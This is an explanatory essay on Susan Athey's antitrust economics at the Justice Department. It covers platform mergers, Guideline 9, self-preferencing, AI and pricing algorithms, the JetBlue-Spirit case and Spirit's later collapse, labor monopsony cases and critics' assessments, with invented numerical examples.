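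The argument is easier to follow with an invented example. Suppose Alder is the dominant online marketplace for bicycle parts and Birch is a small rival. Both charge sellers a 10% commission. Crank, a popular gear maker, sells on both sites until Alder buys it.

Alder can now remove Crank's gears from Birch. Suppose Crank was earning $2 million a year there, and half of that business moves to Alder. Withdrawing the gears costs Alder $1 million a year, so it looks like a bad idea.

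But Birch had 50,000 regular buyers, and 20,000 of them came mainly for the gears. When they leave, some other sellers decide that updating their listings for the remaining 30,000 is not worth the trouble. As those sellers drop out, more buyers leave too. People who used to compare prices on both sites now check only Alder.

Alder can then raise its commission to 12%. If it handles $200 million of sales a year, its commission income rises from $20 million to $24 million, which more than covers the $1 million. Even if sales fell by a tenth, it would collect $21.6 million, and the increase would still cover the $1 million. Sellers pay more and will probably pass some of the cost on to buyers.

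Any step in this argument can fail. If other gears are just as good, few buyers will leave Birch. If shoppers routinely check five sites, Alder cannot raise its commission without losing them. The merger might also have benefits, such as faster delivery. Athey argued that putting this reasoning into the Guidelines would let lawyers spend a trial on the facts instead of building the theory from scratch each time.

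Alder could get much the same result by paying Crank to sell nowhere else. Athey also said that long-term contracts can lock up important participants just as acquisitions can. The Merger Guidelines would not apply to such a contract, but the Sherman Act might. The search case was similar because Google's payments tied up the easiest routes to users.

### The three kinds of competition in Guideline 9

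Department of Justice's *Guideline 9* applies this reasoning to mergers and separates three kinds of competition that a deal can harm:

- Competition between platforms is what Birch loses when Alder buys Crank. Alder could also buy Birch itself, a tool that compares prices across both sites, or data that Birch needs to match buyers with sellers.
- Competition on a platform is the contest among sellers on Alder. Once Alder owns Crank, it may show Crank's gears above better or cheaper ones.
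- Competition to displace a platform comes from services that make people need it less. An example would be software that lets bicycle shops take orders through their own websites. If Alder is dominant, the agencies try to stop even fairly small acquisitions of this kind.

The first kind matters especially to new firms. Athey said that investors would reject an MBA student's proposal to take on a big platform directly. Fairly few plans can work, so a dominant firm can learn what they are and buy any firm that tries them.

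In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about American Express that a court must look at cardholders and merchants together, so harm to merchants alone was not enough. In Guideline 9, the agencies read that decision as applying only to cases under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements, and only to platforms that have to make a sale to both sides at once. In a merger case, they would count harm to Alder's sellers by itself. Alder would surely argue that a marketplace is the kind of platform the Court meant, and that its buyers were better off.

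Athey and Nevo said that the platform material changed little between the draft and the final text, and that many commenters had welcomed it. American Action Forum, a think tank, did not welcome it, and predicted that under the draft the agencies would probably try to block any deal between a platform and one of its participants, whatever the effect on competition. So far this looks wrong, because the agencies did not sue to block any of the 41 big-tech deals in Snyder's study.

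Athey said that much of the academic literature on multi-homing still assumes that people use exactly one platform, or all of them. That leaves out the choice of how many platforms to use, which real platforms work hardest to influence. She had tried to model this choice herself and admitted that "the math got messy". Her reasoning is a good guide to what to look for, but it doesn't provide a formula that an expert witness could apply to any platform merger.

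The law also offers less protection once a dominant firm owns a tool for multi-homing. In the search case, a group of states complained that Google had been slow to support Microsoft's ads in a tool that advertisers use to run campaigns on several search engines, but Mehta ruled for Google on that claim. This is a practical reason to examine such a tool closely when a platform tries to buy it.

### When a platform favors its own products

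The sharpest argument at Antitrust Magazine's panel in July 2024 was about self-preferencing, where a platform favors its own products over those of other sellers. In Guideline 9, the agencies say that a platform operator that also sells on its platform can have a "conflict of interest", because it may want to run a fair marketplace but also wants its own products to win.

Bruce Hoffman thought the term was loaded. He said platforms usually add their own products to attract users, and that studies tend to find that prices fall afterward. Athey said, "I completely disagree," and Hoffman replied, "You're just wrong." Athey pointed out that she had written some of the theory.

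Athey and Hoffman held fairly close views on self-preferencing. Athey agreed that a platform's own products are often harmless, as when a grocery store sells a store brand. Hoffman agreed that self-preferencing can hurt consumers, but only under particular conditions, which he thought were uncommon. They still disagreed about how common the harm is and whether the term "self-preferencing" prejudges it.

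Suppose 100 shoppers search for gears on Alder. If Alder puts the best independent product at the top, 50 of them buy it and Alder earns a $2 commission on each sale, or $100. If it puts Crank's inferior gears at the top, only 40 buy, but Alder makes $5 on each sale, or $200. Suppose also that each shopper who gives up on Alder for good costs it $10 in future profit. Favoring Crank is then more profitable as long as fewer than ten shoppers leave. More might leave if switching is easy, but not if Birch has already collapsed and they have nowhere else to go.

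Research gives some support to both Hoffman and Athey. Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022), in *Should Platforms Be Allowed to Sell on Their Own Marketplaces?*, built a model in which banning platforms from selling often left consumers worse off, which fits Hoffman's view. But in the same model, stopping platforms from steering shoppers toward their own products helped, which fits Athey's. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, recorded what shoppers saw when they searched the site and found that Amazon's own brands ranked above similar products. A higher rank does not in itself harm shoppers, who may like those brands.

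Hoffman therefore has a good case against treating every platform that sells its own products as suspect, but Athey did not argue for that. Her conditions sometimes hold, as in the ad tech case, where publishers could not easily leave and Google's rules steered auctions toward its own exchange. Hoffman also reasonably objects to the term "conflict of interest", which sounds like an accusation even though the agencies define it as something that "can arise".

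### Language models and pricing algorithms

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Valletti asked Athey what artificial intelligence meant for competition. She explained that developers first train a large language model to predict the next words, using as much text as they can find. They can then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, specialized set of data, which takes much less computing power. In her own research, Athey had similarly trained a model on millions of resumes to predict people's next jobs, then adjusted it with reliable government surveys.

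This matters for competition because a small company can build a useful legal or medical product without training a huge model, but it still needs somebody to supply the underlying model on decent terms. Athey wondered how many large models there would be, and whether some companies would have an advantage from data that nobody else could get, such as private messages. She also asked whether specialist products would survive or end up inside the main systems, but said "we don't really know how this is going to work out".

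As of late 2026, several companies sell powerful general-purpose models, so the market does not have a single supplier. Her question about data is harder to answer because Google, for example, has both a leading model and enormous amounts of data on what people search for. Mehta's data-sharing order addresses a small part of that advantage.

Both judges in the Google cases were more willing than Athey to rely on a forecast. According to Montoya, Brinkema counted AI as a possible threat to the ad market when she rejected a breakup, though she accepted that it was less advanced there than in search. Mehta had reasoned similarly. Montoya thinks events since then have gone in Google's favor. If so, the judges gave too much weight to competition that had not yet arrived, but the ad tech order lasts six years, so either view could still prove right.

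Athey was more worried about pricing algorithms. When a ProMarket editor asked about reports that landlords were using shared software to set rents, she would not discuss any particular company, but said she "used to not be as concerned" and had changed her mind as research and facts came in. Algorithms can raise prices through an actual agreement, or because each program learns that the others are unlikely to undercut it. The second is harder to address because there may be no agreement to find. She expected enforcers to stay somewhat behind.

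In August 2024, soon after she left, the Division sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In November 2025 the two sides agreed to a settlement that limits how the software can use landlords' private data. The suit was about competitors sharing information through a common supplier, which is the easier kind of case. It left open what to do when separate algorithms independently arrive at high prices.

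## Her case for economics in enforcement, set against airline and labor cases

When Tom Lenard suggested at the Technology Policy Institute in early 2023 that the agencies' new leaders had downgraded economics, Athey denied it. She spent most of her answer on which economics the Division used. She said that over the past fifty years, economists had worked out how firms compete when buyers lack information, when bargaining or auctions set prices, and when sellers use bundles or exclusive contracts. She added that none of this departed from what she had learned since starting graduate school in 1991, but that some people ignored everything after the mid-1970s.

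Nevo said that if the leaders were rejecting anything, it was the narrow set of ideas known as the Chicago School, which holds that markets usually correct themselves and that most mergers are efficient. Lenard then asked about the consumer welfare standard, which judges a merger or practice by its effect on consumers. The agencies' leaders had said in speeches that they did not find it very useful. Nevo thought this was mostly a dispute about language, because economists already count quality, variety and innovation as part of consumer welfare. Lenard replied that, in that case, there wasn't much of a departure.

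Lenard had a point, because Athey and Nevo were defending the agencies' methods, while the complaint was partly about the agencies' goals. On Chicago Booth Review's podcast, Luigi Zingales said that Kanter and the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, wanted to return to an older view of antitrust, and that "99.9 percent" of economists opposed using antitrust for anything except efficiency. The Division's economists could have been busy and influential while Kanter doubted that efficiency should be the only goal.

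Athey also gave an early version of her risk argument, that a weaker incentive to innovate counts as harm even though nobody can calculate the price of products that don't exist yet. Nevo complained of a "CSI effect", after the television crime series, in which courts come to expect sophisticated statistics in every case, even though nobody can run a regression on a competitor that has not entered the market. But he also said the agencies had often lost because judges accepted the theory and then asked for the facts behind it.

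It also matters whether economists who disagree with a case get a hearing. At Antitrust Magazine's panel, Bruce Hoffman recalled getting 100-page staff memos at the FTC with all the unfavorable evidence in the footnotes. Athey said she was proud of having given dissenters at the Division a full hearing. She said the prospect of a trial helped by giving everyone a reason to look for weaknesses in the case.

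### Complicated markets and simple models

In her April 2023 keynote at the Stigler Center, which ProMarket published, Athey said an investigation should begin with the question "How is competition presenting itself here?" and only later ask which legal category the case belongs in. She described an imaginary past in which one hammer maker bought another, or bought its metal supplier. The usual categories, horizontal and vertical, handle those deals well. They are less useful when a company buys a product that makes it harder for customers to switch away from the company's other products.

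Athey made a similar argument about markets, saying that a single merger can affect several valid ones and that the 2010 Guidelines had already made this clear. Patients usually choose a hospital nearby, so hospitals compete for them locally. But two distant hospitals might both matter to an insurer that covers employers in several cities. A court looking for the "one true market" could miss a problem in one of these markets.

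Tommaso Valletti noticed how often Athey had used the word "complicated". He paraphrased Kanter's recent complaint that "too often, we fit data to models" when the models should fit reality. Valletti took this as a criticism of how economists work, and asked whether Athey's more sophisticated economics would make the problem worse.

She replied that there is "nothing more complicated to work with than the wrong model". If a model leaves out what is driving a company's decisions, she said, people can argue for hours without resolving anything. A graduate student then asked how judges were supposed to follow complex economics. Athey said judges get confused when the economist's account of a business doesn't match the executives' account. She said her MBA students had little technical training but easily understood why a new marketplace struggles to attract buyers before it has sellers.

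A detailed model is not necessarily accurate, though. An expert who keeps adding features until a model matches the documents may just be making one side's story more convincing. The model also has to predict something that the expert can check.

 

The Division did this in its case against the alliance between American Airlines and JetBlue. According to Rose (2025), in *Mergers and Monopolies*, the government's expert estimated how travelers choose between flights and simulated how the alliance would affect fares. The expert then looked at how fares had actually changed when JetBlue entered or left a route, and found similar results. A judge struck down the alliance in May 2023.

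### JetBlue and Spirit

JetBlue was also trying to buy Spirit, an airline that sold very cheap basic tickets and charged extra for almost everything else. JetBlue outbid Frontier, another budget airline, in July 2022. It argued that it needed to be bigger to challenge American, Delta, United and Southwest, which together had about 80% of US airline revenue. It planned to take seats out of Spirit's planes, repaint them and charge its own higher fares.

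The Division sued in 2023 to block JetBlue's merger with Spirit. The two airlines competed on 54 nonstop routes, according to *Testimony of Professor Nancy L. Rose* (2026). Delta and Northwest had overlapped on 11 and United and Continental on 13, according to Bet's *Competition in US Airline Markets*, and the Division had allowed both mergers. JetBlue assumed in its own financial model that fares would rise by 30% once Spirit was gone.

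Spirit also held down fares for people who never flew on it, which economists call the Spirit effect. In 2015 a Delta executive called Delta's Basic Economy ticket "our Spirit match fare". Losing this effect could have raised prices on many more than 54 routes.

The airlines argued that a larger JetBlue would force the big four to cut fares, and that other budget airlines would take over Spirit's routes. They also offered to give airport gates and landing slots to some of those airlines. Judge William Young accepted that the merged airline would probably put more pressure on the big four. But he doubted that other budget airlines would replace Spirit quickly enough, and found that the merger would harm travelers who relied on Spirit's low fares. He blocked the merger on January 16, 2024.

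Suppose the merger costs a million Spirit passengers $40 each but saves 12 million people on other routes $5 each. Travelers as a group gain $20 million. Economists can estimate both effects, but whether to add them together is a legal and political choice. Courts have generally refused to let benefits in one market excuse harm in another, so the merger could still be illegal. Rumin and Ferrara, in *Blocked JetBlue-Spirit Deal Illustrates New Antitrust Approach*, treat the case as a prominent example of how the agencies now handle such benefits. Hoffman regretted that the 2023 Guidelines had dropped a 2010 footnote that let the agencies weigh such benefits in some cases.

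When the magazine's panelists each named a case that illustrated the new Guidelines, Athey chose the Spirit case. She said it looked "vanilla" at first, but she liked that Young considered cost-conscious customers separately and took the risk-assessment approach seriously. The case also suits her method, because Spirit mattered more for how it competed than for its size. She did not say what part, if any, she played in it.

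### Spirit's collapse

The companies gave up on the merger in March 2024. Spirit filed for bankruptcy that November and again in August 2025, and it stopped flying on May 2, 2026. Its chief executive said that bondholders had agreed to a rescue plan in March, but that a sudden rise in fuel prices caused by the war with Iran had made it unworkable. Days later, a lawyer for Spirit apologized in court to Americans "who may now be priced entirely out", according to The Mining Journal's *Summer travelers who relied on Spirit Airlines may struggle* (2026).

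The White House partly blamed Spirit's failure on the Biden administration's opposition to the merger, according to This Was News' *News on May 02, 2026* (2026). Reason's *How both Biden and Trump helped kill Spirit Airlines* (2026) concluded that no single factor was wholly responsible. Sitaraman (2026), in *How to Think About Spirit’s Failure—and the Airline Crisis*, argued that if airlines like Spirit can survive only through mergers or bailouts, something is wrong with the industry.

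Nancy Rose, an MIT economist who once held the Division's top economics job, gave the fullest defense of the lawsuit to block JetBlue's merger with Spirit. "Antitrust did not kill Spirit Airlines," she told a House subcommittee in June 2026. She argued that JetBlue would have ended Spirit's low fares soon after the merger, so the ruling gave travelers at least two more years of them.

Rose also pointed out that the airlines never used the failing-firm defense. It would have required them to show that Spirit was about to fail, had little hope of reorganizing and had no buyer that posed less danger to competition. But Spirit's executives had testified that they had a plan to return to profit, and Frontier had been eager to buy the company. Rose thought that 19 months of waiting for the JetBlue deal had probably weakened Spirit too.

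Her argument is strong on fares but weaker on jobs and planes. JetBlue might have kept many of Spirit's planes flying, though at higher fares. The cost of the deal might also have caused JetBlue to fail. By November 2026, Elliott (2026) was warning in *The Spirit holiday fare deficit* that a JetBlue collapse could cost travelers even more than Spirit's had.

The collapse shows that blocking a merger has its own risks, though it doesn't show that Young misread the evidence, since he could not have known about a fuel shock two years away. Athey's public remarks on risk were mostly about what a merger might destroy, and much less about whether the company being bought could survive without it.

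### Employers with market power

Lenard also asked Athey how the Division traded off the interests of workers and consumers. She said the simplest textbook models have no such trade-off, and she usually used nurses as her example. If the only two hospitals in a city merge, the new owner can hold down wages by hiring fewer nurses. Patients then get worse care, and fewer people train as nurses.

This is monopsony power, which Ioana Marinescu and a co-author defined as the power to pay workers less than they contribute to the employer's bottom line.

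To put invented numbers on Athey's example, suppose each nurse is worth $50 an hour to a hospital, and the hourly wage needed to attract L nurses is 10 + 0.4L dollars. If many hospitals compete, they bid the wage up to $50 and hire 100 nurses, since 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 50.

A single employer behaves differently because it has to raise everyone's wage to attract one more nurse. It can hire 50 nurses at $30 an hour, or $1,500 in total. To hire a 51st, it must pay all of them $30.40, or $1,550.40 in total. The extra nurse would cost $50.40 but is worth only $50, so the hospital stops at 50. In general, the wage bill for L nurses is 10L + 0.4L², so one more nurse adds about 10 + 0.8L, which equals 50 when L is 50.

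The hospital now makes $20 an hour on each nurse, or $1,000 an hour in all. But the nurses are $1,500 an hour worse off, counting both the lower pay and the lost jobs. The $500 difference is the value lost because nurses no longer do work they would gladly have done for less than it was worth.

With two competing hospitals, the result is in between. If each decides how many nurses to hire while taking the other's hiring as given, they employ about 67 in total at roughly $36.67. A merger would then cut about 17 jobs and lower the wage by almost $7. The lower wage would not lead the merged hospital to treat more patients, because hiring another nurse would cost it more than before.

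Real labor markets are more complicated than this example. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024) objected that greater efficiency and greater buying power are often "two sides of the same coin", and that it is hard to say where one labor market ends and another begins. The example also assumes that every nurse earns the same wage. If employers negotiate pay with each nurse, they may be able to lower it without hiring fewer nurses, so patients might not suffer.

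Some good evidence supports Athey's side. In Rose's summary of a study by Prager and Schmitt, the hospital mergers that raised concentration most slowed wage growth, but only for workers whose skills were specific to the industry. This is what the theory predicts, since cleaners can find work outside hospitals more easily than nurses can. The evidence concerns pay and does not show that patients were worse off.

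### The labor cases

The Division's economists publish an annual review of their work, and Athey was the first-named author of the one for 2022–2023. *The Year in Review* (Athey, Chicu, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) discusses a health care company that had pleaded guilty to conspiring to hold down the wages of school nurses. Athey and her colleagues noted that some nurses may care so much about working school hours that only a few employers really compete for them. If those employers agree on a wage, they can get the same result as the single hospital.

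The poultry cases were similar. In July 2022 the Division sued three processors over a long-running conspiracy to suppress plant workers' pay, and filed proposed settlements the same day. A fourth processor settled in May 2023. The workers had learned specialized skills, such as cutting up carcasses quickly, that may be worth little to other employers. Athey had been in the job only about a month when the Division sued, so she can't have had much to do with the original investigation.

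The next annual review, dated November 2024 on Marinescu's website, covers chicken growers, who raise birds under contract for processors. The Division stopped one processor, Koch Foods, from charging growers a penalty for ending their contracts. Such a charge has much the same effect as a cut in the pay a rival can offer, because a grower who switches must first pay the penalty.

Penguin Random House's attempt to buy Simon & Schuster is the clearest example of a merger that threatened workers, if authors count as workers. The Division defined a market for "anticipated top sellers", books that publishers expected to sell especially well, with a cutoff of at least $250,000 for the advance. The publishers objected that nobody in the industry used the term. Judge Florence Pan replied that such books could exist anyway, and she treated the cutoff as a useful tool, not a rigid line.

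The harm is easiest to see in an auction. Suppose Penguin Random House would pay up to $500,000 for a book, Simon & Schuster $450,000 and a third publisher $350,000. Penguin wins by paying slightly more than $450,000. After the merger, it only has to beat $350,000, and the author loses about $100,000. If the third publisher would pay up to $480,000, the merger makes no difference to that author.

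The economists therefore needed to know how often the two houses were each other's closest rival. If one publisher cut its offers, it would lose some books, and the economists estimated what share of those would go to the other. They put the results into an auction model. Pan blocked the merger in the fall of 2022. This was a success for the kind of economics Athey argued for, but the Division had filed the case before she arrived, and the trial opened at the start of August 2022, only a week after the poultry suit.

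### Harm before a merger closes

The same review covers a more unusual case, in which the Division sued in June 2022 to stop the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton from buying EverWatch. The two companies were preparing to bid against each other for a National Security Agency contract, and the Division argued that the agreement to merge would harm competition before the deal closed. If Booz Allen was about to own EverWatch, it would lose little if EverWatch won the contract, so each company had less reason to bid low.

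The logic is sound, but the market consisted essentially of one agency's needs, and the Division had to persuade a judge that the companies would bid less aggressively. Starting with incentives, as Athey recommended, helped the economists find a harm that a standard merger analysis might have missed, but in October 2022 the judge refused to stop the deal.

### Two economists' assessments

Michael Salinger, a Boston University economist who once ran the FTC's Bureau of Economics, argued in *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and The Role of Economics* (2024) that the Guidelines relied heavily on legal analysis and shifted the emphasis from protecting the people who benefit from competition to protecting competitors. He thought the agencies were giving up their main advantage over the courts, which can read old cases for themselves but, he wrote, do not have economists.

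Athey's best evidence was the history of hospital merger cases. After the agencies lost a series of them, FTC economists studied how earlier hospital mergers had affected prices. They developed new methods with academic economists, and the agencies started winning.

Salinger supported tougher enforcement through lower concentration thresholds, partly because companies treat any threshold as a safe harbor. But he thought the agencies had misunderstood vertical mergers. If Toyota bought Honda, it would have a reason to raise prices, because some of the customers it drove away would buy Hondas. When a manufacturer buys its supplier, it can have a reason to cut prices, because each extra sale also earns money for the supplier. The agencies count the incentive to raise prices as a main effect of a merger but leave the incentive to cut them for the companies to prove in rebuttal, although both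 come from the same kind of calculation.

On vertical mergers, the best reply is that a contract may already have removed the double markup. That justifies asking the companies for evidence, but it doesn't really answer Salinger's complaint about inconsistency. His broader charge is easier to answer with the cases. Judge Young's ruling against JetBlue's purchase of Spirit protected travelers, and the other airlines would probably have welcomed the end of Spirit's low fares. Judge Pan's ruling against Penguin Random House's purchase of Simon & Schuster protected authors. The Division used plenty of economics in both trials, regardless of how much weight the Guidelines give it.

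Rose was more optimistic about what economics can do. In her 2025 address, she called it integral to enforcement and said that bridging the gap between economists and judges, who rarely have training in the subject, was critical at trial. She also argued that insisting on a strong economic framework can discipline decisions and keep politics out of them.

The best reply to that last claim is that economic analysis can't discipline officials who decide before hearing it. Rose's testimony a year later includes a reported example. She cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Justice Department's leaders had closed an investigation of Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery before the staff could present their recommendation to object.

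It may still matter to other enforcers. The Division and a group of states sued the concert company Live Nation in May 2024, near the end of Athey's tenure, and the Department settled mid-trial in March 2026. Most of the states continued without the Department, and in April a jury found for them on every claim.
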